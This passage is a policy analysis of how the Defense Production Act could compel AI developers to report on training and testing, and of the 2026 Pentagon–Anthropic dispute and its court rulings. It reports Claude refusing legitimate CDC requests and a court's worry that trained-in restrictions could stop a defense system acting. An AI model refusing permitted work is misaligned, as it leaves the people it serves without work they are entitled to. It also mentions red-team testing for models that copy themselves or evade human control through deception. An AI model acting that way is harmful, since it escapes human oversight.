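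The Cato Institute's writers object more broadly to government intervention in the economy. Grabow objects mainly to subsidies for favored industries, while Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy, is more concerned about the effect on AI companies. In the institute's *Expert Available* (2026), she calls the Pentagon's threat an overstep by the executive branch. She warns that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government is willing to do to change their products, and that foreign governments might copy the tactic against American firms.

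The National Taxpayers Union takes a milder position in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. The group accepts that the Act is useful in a real crisis but urges Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing it. It fears that stretching the Act to new uses will endanger its legitimate ones.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, share that fear, though they want a strong Act. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees the Act. In the committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, they accuse the administration of seeking to "extort" companies that will not help it surveil Americans or build killer robots. They argue that Congress passed the Act to mobilize industry, and that using it as a weapon against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support. They do not call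 for a new AI law in the statement.

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules. He writes that the choice of values for military AI is "too important to be resolved by a Cold War-era production statute." He thinks that if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and that the threat would never have arisen.

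Michael also appeals to Congress's authority, but he thinks Congress has already set the rules. He points to existing surveillance laws and the department's own regulations on autonomous weapons, and concludes that a company should not add to them. Rozenshtein agrees that a company should not have the last word, but replies that Congress has not set any substantive rules for military AI.

Bullock and colleagues partly agree with Rozenshtein about regulation in general. They say that a full system for tracking and licensing AI would almost certainly need a new law, and that presidents should not normally create such a system on their own. They looked at the Act because legislation might be months or years away. Baker also wants Congress to legislate, but by updating the Defense Production Act for AI rather than looking for another instrument.

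### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points:

1. Whether the government can demand regular reports on AI training. Bullock and colleagues think section 705 is broad enough, while Mehra would allow disclosure requirements only for concrete defense needs.
2. Whether the threat of an order is enough. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can give officials the leverage they need, in which case its legal limits may matter less than they seem to.
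3. Whether an order can force a developer to change its contract terms or its model. The Pentagon's threat assumed that the Act could at least override the terms, and Dodge says that neither change has a precedent.
4. Whether the government can stop a training run or withdraw a model. Bullock and colleagues describe how Title I might restrict development in theory, but officials have usually used the priority power to increase production.
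5. Who can check the use of these powers. Baker relies on the courts, on annual reports to Congress and on the Act's expiry dates, while Michael would leave the rules for military AI to Congress, the president and the agencies.

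## Whether the Act lets the government demand reports on AI training

Inspection has the clearest basis in the Act of the four acts of correction, because section 705 lets the government demand information. According to the Commerce Department, AI developers reported on their models under President Biden's 2023 order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had turned regular reporting into a regulation. Whether a future president could require the reports again depends mostly on how far a law about defense production extends to the safety of AI models.

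### What section 705 allows

Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to do any of the following:

- obtain information and require reports
- require people to keep records
- inspect "books, records, and other writings, premises or property"
- take sworn testimony

He can make these demands of "any person," so a developer that has never sold anything to the military is covered too.

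The main limit is the purpose of the demand. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act or of rules and orders under it. Records of rated orders plainly qualify, because without them the government could hardly check whether a company had put a rated order first. Companies that handle these orders must keep accurate records of the transactions for at least three years, and Commerce cites section 705 in the Federal Register (2026) as the basis for that rule.

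In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. Officials therefore do not need a rated order or a suspected violation to justify asking questions about an industry.

Before the government can demand reports, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.

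If a person defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, the same as for disobeying a rated order, though there are proposals for higher penalties. A person who receives a subpoena has the right to a lawyer and to a record of the testimony.

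A company can ask the government to treat its answers as confidential. Officials then may not disclose them unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

The words "premises or property" in section 705 seem broad enough to let the government inspect the servers on which a model runs, not just documents about the model. A government lawyer might also argue that weights are a kind of information. But when someone defies a subpoena, section 705 lets a court order only testimony and documents. To get its specialists into a data center, the government would probably have to rely on section 706, which allows a court to enforce any provision of the Act. The 2023 order required companies only to report who held the weights and how the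 weights were protected, not to hand over a copy.

### How Commerce surveys other industries

The government usually conducts research under section 705 through questionnaires from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS says it has completed more than 60 industry surveys since 1986, and lists rocket propulsion, semiconductors and healthcare among the sectors it has worked with. Congress added the sentence about industry studies in 2003, 17 years after the program began, which suggests that Congress knew of the practice and approved of it.

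Answers are compulsory. Under the regulations in BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys*, a company must respond completely and on time, and a private non-disclosure agreement is no excuse. That could matter to an AI developer whose contracts with cloud companies or outside testers contain secrecy clauses. The bureau may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, or has been in business for less than a year. (The last of these could cover a new AI company with a great deal of money and computing power, although the exemption is not automatic.)

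Most surveys take little time. The bureau estimated in a Federal Register notice that 28,000 respondents would each spend 8 to 14 hours responding. Respondents typically answer questions about staff, finances, production, suppliers and research.

In a typical example, the Pentagon and Commerce began surveying about 500 companies involved in additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, on November 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026). Before the military can use a printed part, someone has to approve the raw material, machine settings, software and finished shape, which can take years and is especially hard on small suppliers. The survey covers capital spending, machine use, software, and supplies of metal powder and other feedstock. Officials plan to use the combined answers to set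 common standards and decide where to invest.

This survey is easy to connect to the Act because the government wants more of a product for military use and is asking the companies that make it what prevents them from producing more.

Even so, companies may hesitate to give the government their secrets. *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, a trade press article, noted recent accusations that Commerce's leadership had overlooked transfers of American technology to China. The article still predicted that companies would answer, some "with trepidation," because refusing would hurt their business with the Pentagon. AI developers would have similar worries about disclosing details of their training methods or the security of their weights.

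### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. It tied the reports to the Act by stating that their purpose was to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for the national defense and critical infrastructure.

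The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." These are large, general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, which makes sense because someone with the weights can easily remove them.

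Section 4.2(a) required these companies to report on three subjects "on an ongoing basis":

- **Training.** Companies had to describe current and planned work on such models, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** They had to report who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
- **Tests.** They had to give the results of red-team testing, in which people deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and describe what they had done to make the model safer.

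The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any such tests they had run on biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself or spread.

The interim rule covered only tests that "the company has conducted." A developer that had not tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no result to report. According to Boak, companies had agreed on categories of safety tests when reporting began but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Two companies could therefore both report that a model had passed after running tests of very different difficulty.

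The order also required anyone who acquired, built or possessed a computing cluster above a certain size to report its location and total computing power. This requirement covered cloud companies and other owners as well as AI developers.

### How large a training run had to be

The order used temporary thresholds until Commerce could set its own. It covered a model if training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. It covered a cluster if the machines were in one data center, had fast enough connections between them, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second.

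If each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, a cluster of 100,000 chips completes 4 × 10^19 a second and reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, so the threshold was out of reach for almost anyone without tens of thousands of chips.

The cluster threshold is based on a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, which is higher than the speed it reaches in practice. If each chip has a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 chips have a combined maximum of 10^20. The two thresholds roughly match, because a cluster just large enough to be reported, working at 40 percent of its maximum, could train a model just large enough to be reported in about a month. The government could learn about the cluster before its owner had used it to train anything.

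The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would reach it in about three days, so a much smaller organization could reach it.

In its September 2024 proposed rule, the Commerce Department wrote that the threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use," citing an April 2024 survey of large models by Rahman, Owen and You (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It expected that number to grow, though it could raise the thresholds to limit the growth.

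A count of operations is easy to check, but it measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the resulting model. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations and stay below a fixed threshold, while a growing number of ordinary models cross it as chips get cheaper. To address this, the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly.

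### What companies reported before the revocation

Commerce sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, these models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later called this a "pilot survey." The information it sought was commercially sensitive. OpenAI had disclosed little about the successor to GPT-4, and Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* pointed out that the government might be the first to know when work on GPT-5 really began.

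In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would notify the bureau of any covered training run or cluster it planned in the next six months, with notices due by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit an incomplete response, and seven days to answer requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

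The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, compared with 8 to 14 hours for an ordinary survey. The cost would be small for a company that can afford 100,000 chips, but the difference shows that the bureau meant to follow AI developers much more closely than other manufacturers.

The proposal also raised the order's threshold for the connection speed between a cluster's machines from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, but dropped the condition that the machines all sit in one data center. It left biological models for a separate survey. It defined training to include the later stages in which a developer adjusts a model's behavior, but did not specify whether a company should add the operations in those stages to the original run's total.

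In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* reported that developers had told the department about their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) made the same claim in almost the same words. Neither document names a company, describes any test result, or gives the number of reports.

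Section 705's confidentiality rule partly explains this silence, since the government could not have published a developer's answers without a special determination. But it could have published the number of respondents, because BIS normally reserves the right to publish aggregated survey information. The public record is good evidence that some companies answered, but it gives no way to judge whether their answers were complete or whether officials learned anything the companies had not already announced.

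BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until October 11, 2024. In November, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not finalized. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The regulations that BIS posts for companies receiving its surveys end at section 702.6 and lack section 702.7, which the rule would have added for AI.

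No court appears to have ruled on the requirement. Companies had little reason to sue, because they could submit their safety reports confidentially, and a lawsuit might have attracted more attention than the reports. After the revocation, there was no requirement to challenge.

The revocation did not change section 705. In the proposed rule, the bureau had cited the Act and Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order that delegates the president's powers under the Act, as well as the order that Trump revoked. A later president could therefore order new reports without new legislation, and the same legal dispute would follow.

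### Whether safety reports help administer the Act

The strongest argument against the reports is based on the words "enforcement or the administration" in section 705, which limit what information the government can demand. The Act gives the government programs to administer, such as rated orders, allocations and payments for new factories. A quarterly report on whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen does not obviously help the government administer any of them. If the government can demand any information that might matter to national security, the limit in section 705 has no practical effect.

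A developer could add that an industry study normally ends. Companies answer the additive manufacturing survey once, and it leads to a strategy. The AI rule would have applied for as long as a company trained large models, with follow-up questions every quarter, which looks more like bank supervision than a survey. BIS also tells ordinary survey recipients that their individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding, but it planned to use answers under the AI rule to determine which models were secure enough for defense products. A developer would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine.

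Commerce replied in the Federal Register notice that AI had become part of the defense industry. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to make their equipment more accurate and easier to maneuver. Makers of satellites and radar use them to separate signals from noise. Commerce said the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing advanced models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate more development. This is very close to the reason for the additive manufacturing survey, and it justifies questions about training plans and clusters well.

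The department gave a similar reason for asking about security. The military cannot rely on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate, so officials need to know how developers protect it. They also need to know how reliable a model is before anyone uses it where an accident could kill people. Both arguments concern whether the model works as a defense product, which an industry study can reasonably examine.

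The argument is weaker for tests of how outsiders might misuse a model. Commerce argued that foreign adversaries or other groups might use advanced models to develop weapons, and that the government had to know about this risk to decide whether the defense industry needed new investment in response. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, which supports Commerce's argument, but the connection to production depends on investments the government might never make. A court could accept the questions about clusters and security but reject those about biological weapons or self-copying models, even though these are the risks that worry safety researchers most.

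The proposal was especially vulnerable to legal challenge where it asked for "other information" about safety, reliability, or "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." Commerce presented this as a subject that the 2023 order required, but section 4.2 of the order lists only training, weights and tests. The request is also so open-ended that it is hard to reconcile with the precondition that an official define the scope of an inquiry before it begins.

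The argument that there was no emergency is much weaker, because section 705 does not require one. The order's critics may have confused two of its provisions. A separate part of section 4.2 directed Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Biden based that requirement on an emergency law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. He used neither for the reports from American developers.

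On balance, the text favors the government on most of what it asked for. Section 705 allows "reports," sets no limit on how often the president may require them, and lets him decide whether they are needed. In 2003 Congress added a sentence providing that the power "includes" industry studies, so those studies are an example of what the power covers and not necessarily its limit. The record of past surveys is somewhat more favorable to the companies.

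### What the government could do with a report

The reporting provision required companies to disclose their test results but did not set a safety standard that models had to meet. A company that reported an alarming result had met its obligation and could then release the model. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, implied a stricter requirement when he told Boak in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar."

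Officials could still have refused to buy the model, paid for research on defenses, or asked the company to wait. Commerce wrote in its proposal that reports would help it decide whether "action is needed" to make models safer and more secure, but the proposed regulation only required developers to notify the department and answer its questions. The government would have needed a different power to force a developer to withdraw a model.

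The timetable would also have limited what officials could do. Suppose a company told the bureau on April 15 that it would start a covered training run the next day. At the speed of the 100,000-chip cluster above, the run would end around May 15. Even if the bureau sent questions that same day, April 15, the answers would not be due until May 15. If the company decided on the run only after April 15, its next regular notice would not be due until July 15. The requirement to declare plans six months ahead would give officials earlier notice of runs that companies scheduled early, but not of sudden changes of plan.

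Confidentiality would have made it harder for officials to warn people outside the government. If a company's report showed that a model could find weaknesses in hospital software, officials could not have published the company's answers unless the government determined that keeping them secret harmed the national defense. The proposed rule kept this protection and included no special procedure for urgent warnings.

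### Voluntary testing and the 2026 framework

The government has since relied more on agreements with developers. In 2026 an executive order created a voluntary framework for frontier models, the most advanced ones, and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Under this framework, developers do not need the government's permission to release a model and do not face section 705's penalties if they decline to take part.

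In May 2026, Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also announced its own agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models*. These followed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The terms of those earlier agreements have since changed.

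These agreements let government specialists test a model themselves, while the 2023 order only let them read the results of whatever tests the company had chosen to run. But the access depends on the developer's consent, so it does not amount to a correction right, and the developer that officials most want to examine may refuse.

Voluntary testing could also make compulsory reports harder to justify. Before it uses section 705, the government must confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If CAISI has tested a model thoroughly, the developer could argue that Commerce already has what it needs. Commerce could answer that a test of a finished model reveals little about future training plans or the security of the weights. Commerce would have a much stronger case against a developer that had refused to let CAISI test any of its models.

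### What would settle the question

If a developer refused to report on its AI training, a court could settle whether the Act lets the government demand the report. BIS would issue a subpoena, the developer would ignore it, and the government would ask a district court to enforce it. The judge would have to decide whether the information was necessary or appropriate to the administration of the Act.

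The result of a court challenge would depend heavily on what the government had asked for. The government would probably win if it had sent a single survey on chips, staff and training plans, since Commerce has run similar surveys for decades. But that win would establish little about safety reports. A more useful test would be a case where a company with no defense business refused to provide quarterly test results on biological weapons or self-copying. If the government won that case, section 705 could support a permanent system of safety reporting.

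Congress could settle the matter without waiting for a lawsuit by amending section 705. It made a similar change in 2003, when it added industry studies to the section. One more sentence could authorize regular reports on the training and testing of AI models, or limit the power to occasional surveys of what industry can produce.

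## Whether the threat of an order is enough: the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms despite his threat to use the Act, and he then excluded the company from defense work under procurement law. The dispute is the best evidence so far on whether threatening to use the Act can change an AI developer's behavior, but it is hard to interpret because Hegseth made other threats at the same meeting.

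### From the January memorandum to the February deadline

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. The contract terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for the public and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These facts were undisputed in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. In July 2025, with both restrictions in force, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

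That fall the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Officials had 180 days to add it, according to Rozenshtein.

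Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued over the terms by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to March. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he wrote that AI made things possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

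The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic prohibited. According to the radio station WFMD, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little practical effect on the department. The department objected to a supplier setting the limits.

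Hegseth made this argument to Amodei in person on February 24. The court's account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

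Some of the best-known details come from unnamed sources. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior defense official described the idea as forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. Heck's account mentions only the restrictions on use, so it is unclear whether Hegseth was threatening to make Anthropic change its contract or retrain Claude. Another official told Axios before the meeting that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now."

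Axios also reported that Hegseth brought up a claim that Anthropic had questioned its partner Palantir about Claude's use in the American raid against Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied the claim.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply chain risk and that defense contractors could not do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

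### The exclusion and two lawsuits

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defense work. Hegseth formalized his designation of Anthropic on March 3 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from department systems and prohibited contractors from using them in department work. Hegseth also relied on a second procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252.

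Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the other measures in California, where Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in a preliminary ruling on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while that case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the appeals judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order, in which the judges say Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation.

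On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no hearing before acting, and had misapplied section 3252. The government's written justification was a four-page memorandum, which mainly argued that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once it was running in a national security system. The government's lawyers had backed away from that argument, leaving the claim that the department could not trust a company that had criticized it in the press. Lin also noted that after the designation officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic, had told it that they were "very close," and were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos.

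The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that Hegseth had enough support for his finding of risk. The law defines a supply chain risk to include the chance that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even if the motive is good. It rejected the free speech claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

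The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different statutes, and section 3252 requires an "adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the judges saw the danger from Anthropic differently. Lin emphasized that Anthropic restricted the military only by contract, and could neither see how the department used Claude Gov nor technically enforce the restrictions. Katsas worried that the company could train its restrictions into the model, so that a defense system might fail to act when needed. Both could be right, because a developer may have no control over a copy that is already running and still decide how to train the next version.

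Katsas also wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined one such incident, which the government's lawyers had cited repeatedly, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in a military operation, but it shows that trained-in safeguards can block legitimate government work.

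On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings favoring the executive branch since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). A case history listed the case as ongoing in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

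### What became of the threat to use the Act

No order under the Act forcing an AI developer to accept new terms appears to have become public by late 2026. A willing developer could have accepted an ordinary priority rating without attracting attention, because the Defense Department uses these ratings routinely. An order against an unwilling developer would be harder to hide, because the developer would have a strong reason to sue.

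The administration took a cooperative approach to AI companies after the AI security incidents of July to September 2026. On September 29 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and Vice President J.D. Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). It is unclear whether any official proposed using the Act in response to the incidents. The administration was still willing to use it elsewhere. In October, when Trump invoked the Act for the oil industry, Vance said the administration would use it to expand a refinery in Texas, Reuters reported.

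### Whether the threat changed anyone's behavior

Rozenshtein applied Baker's point about leverage to Anthropic the day after the February meeting. He argued that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make the company give in, and that the legal uncertainty might even be intentional. Making a threat takes little effort, and a court has little to review until an official signs an order.

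An actual order would add pressure. Willful disobedience is a crime, so Charlie Bullock, a researcher who had studied the Act's use for AI oversight, expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Courts can sometimes grant one within days, but until then the government would have what it wanted. A company that expects this might prefer to negotiate.

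Other developers' agreements with the Pentagon give Rozenshtein's argument some support, but their timing makes them weak evidence about the Act. He cited reports that leading AI companies had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed for classified work too. By his account, these companies had agreed by February 25, one day after Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and Axios described xAI's contract as recent on the day of the meeting. The companies may have wanted the business, had no objection to the terms, or expected the January memorandum to leave them no choice. Unless officials had also privately threatened them with the Act, a threat to use it cannot explain agreements made before Hegseth threatened Anthropic.

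Anthropic's refusal is the main evidence that the threat of an order is not enough. The company kept both restrictions despite a deadline, a direct warning from a cabinet secretary and several threats. The government then chose to stop using Claude instead of compelling Anthropic to supply it. Given how much officials said they needed the model, they would have had good reason to try the Act if they had been confident it could get them Claude on their own terms. They may have doubted their legal position. They may also have wanted to make an example of the company, as Lin concluded, or Trump's post may have settled the matter before they had decided.

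Hegseth threatened several things at once, so nobody can measure the effect of the Act from this case. Anthropic stood to lose its Pentagon agreement, its work for other agencies and its business with defense contractors. If it had agreed on February 27, fear of the designation would have explained the decision just as well as fear of the Act. Its refusal shows that the threats together were not enough to make this company agree by that deadline, but not how a developer with weaker objections, or one facing the Act alone, would have responded.

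The threats may also have reinforced each other. Anthropic had offered to leave, which is normally how a supplier escapes terms it dislikes. An order under the Act would have taken that option away, and the designation would have punished the company for using it. But the threat to compel Anthropic's services also revealed how badly the Pentagon needed Claude, which may have made the threat to remove Claude less believable.

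Money may also have mattered less than it seems. Under a rated order, the government would have paid Anthropic its usual price, whereas the designation cut off revenue, so a company mainly concerned with income should have feared the designation more. The Act threatened Anthropic's ability to decide what its model would do, which the company also cared about.

Public disputes are also a poor guide to how often threats work, because they are mostly cases in which the developer refused. A developer that gives in quietly has no reason to announce why, and officials have no reason to embarrass it.

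The September ruling probably reduces the government's need to threaten AI companies with the Act. Unless the full court reverses it, the department can exclude a developer that rejects its contract terms and builds restrictions into its model, without having to defend a new reading of the Act. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the dissent by Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that a contractor could now "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being labeled a national security threat.

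But exclusion gives the government much less control over a model than an order would. It puts no pressure on a developer that does not want defense business, either directly or through contractors. Even a developer that wants that business can accept losing it and leave its model unchanged, as Anthropic did.

### Informal requests during the Vietnam War

Federal courts have considered pressure under the Act before. In the 1960s Eastern Air Lines ordered nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, and 90 of them arrived a total of 7,426 days late. A jury found that none of the delay was excusable, and the trial court entered judgment against the manufacturer, by then called McDonnell Douglas, for about $24.6 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the judgment in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (Ainsworth, 1976).

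Airliners and military aircraft had the same DO rating, so a supplier could not automatically put the military first. As the war grew, the Defense Department asked for the airliners' rating to be removed. The aviation industry objected, and the department withdrew the request on the condition that manufacturers informally give preference to particular military orders. The head of the Office of Emergency Planning approved the arrangement in a July 1966 letter, calling it a voluntary agreement. He also asked the Secretary of Commerce to issue directives where needed to guarantee delivery.

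Officials told individual companies that they would get a formal directive if they resisted. An executive at Pratt & Whitney, which made Douglas' engines, said the company complied to keep the priority rating on its commercial orders. The president of Menasco, which made landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first was in his company's economic interest, but that he believed he had no choice but to comply.

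The trial judge had told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay. Judge Ainsworth held that the Act also lets the government seek priority through informal persuasion, written or oral, and that section 707 protects companies that comply with such requests from damages. He noted that in 1950, while Congress was considering the Act, the Secretary of Commerce had described its mandatory powers as a "big stick" for encouraging voluntary cooperation. The court ordered a new trial because a jury still had to decide which delays the government's policy had caused.

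This is better evidence for Baker's view than anything in the Anthropic dispute. Several companies acted against their commercial interests because they expected an order, and the government rarely had to issue one. But officials asked only for earlier delivery of goods the companies already made, and the Act plainly lets the government demand that. Ainsworth stressed that resistance would have been futile, because the officials making the requests could have changed the ratings or issued directives at once. Anthropic had more reason to resist, because it is disputed whether the Act lets the government impose the changes Hegseth wanted.

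*Eastern Air Lines* also protects only companies that comply. If a developer put Pentagon work first after an informal request and a displaced customer sued, the developer could cite the case in its defense. The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether the government may punish a company that refuses such a request, and its decision does not bind the federal courts in California or Washington, D.C., where Anthropic sued.

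### A supplier both risky and indispensable

Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile. An order under the Act would treat Claude as something the government must have, while a supply chain risk designation would treat its maker as a danger. Lin made the same point in August. The threat to use the Act was meant to give the government leverage, but it helped Anthropic in court because Lin counted it as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

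No official seems to have answered this charge directly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, came closest. After the D.C. Circuit's order in April, he wrote that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if they are part of its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in court, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that a "mission-critical" supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

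This is a reasonable answer to the general charge. A hospital that depends on one oxygen supplier has a problem if that supplier might stop deliveries over a disagreement. Dependence makes an unreliable supplier more dangerous, so Anthropic could be both indispensable and a risk.

The answer is less convincing for what the government actually claimed. Officials initially said that Anthropic might tamper with its deployed models, and nobody who believed that would want to compel the company to keep supplying them. An order under the Act would have kept Claude in military systems, with the same engineers maintaining it under compulsion. Continued talks about Mythos are also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage and fit better with a concern about contract terms, which the D.C. Circuit accepted as a sufficient reason for exclusion under the 2018 law.

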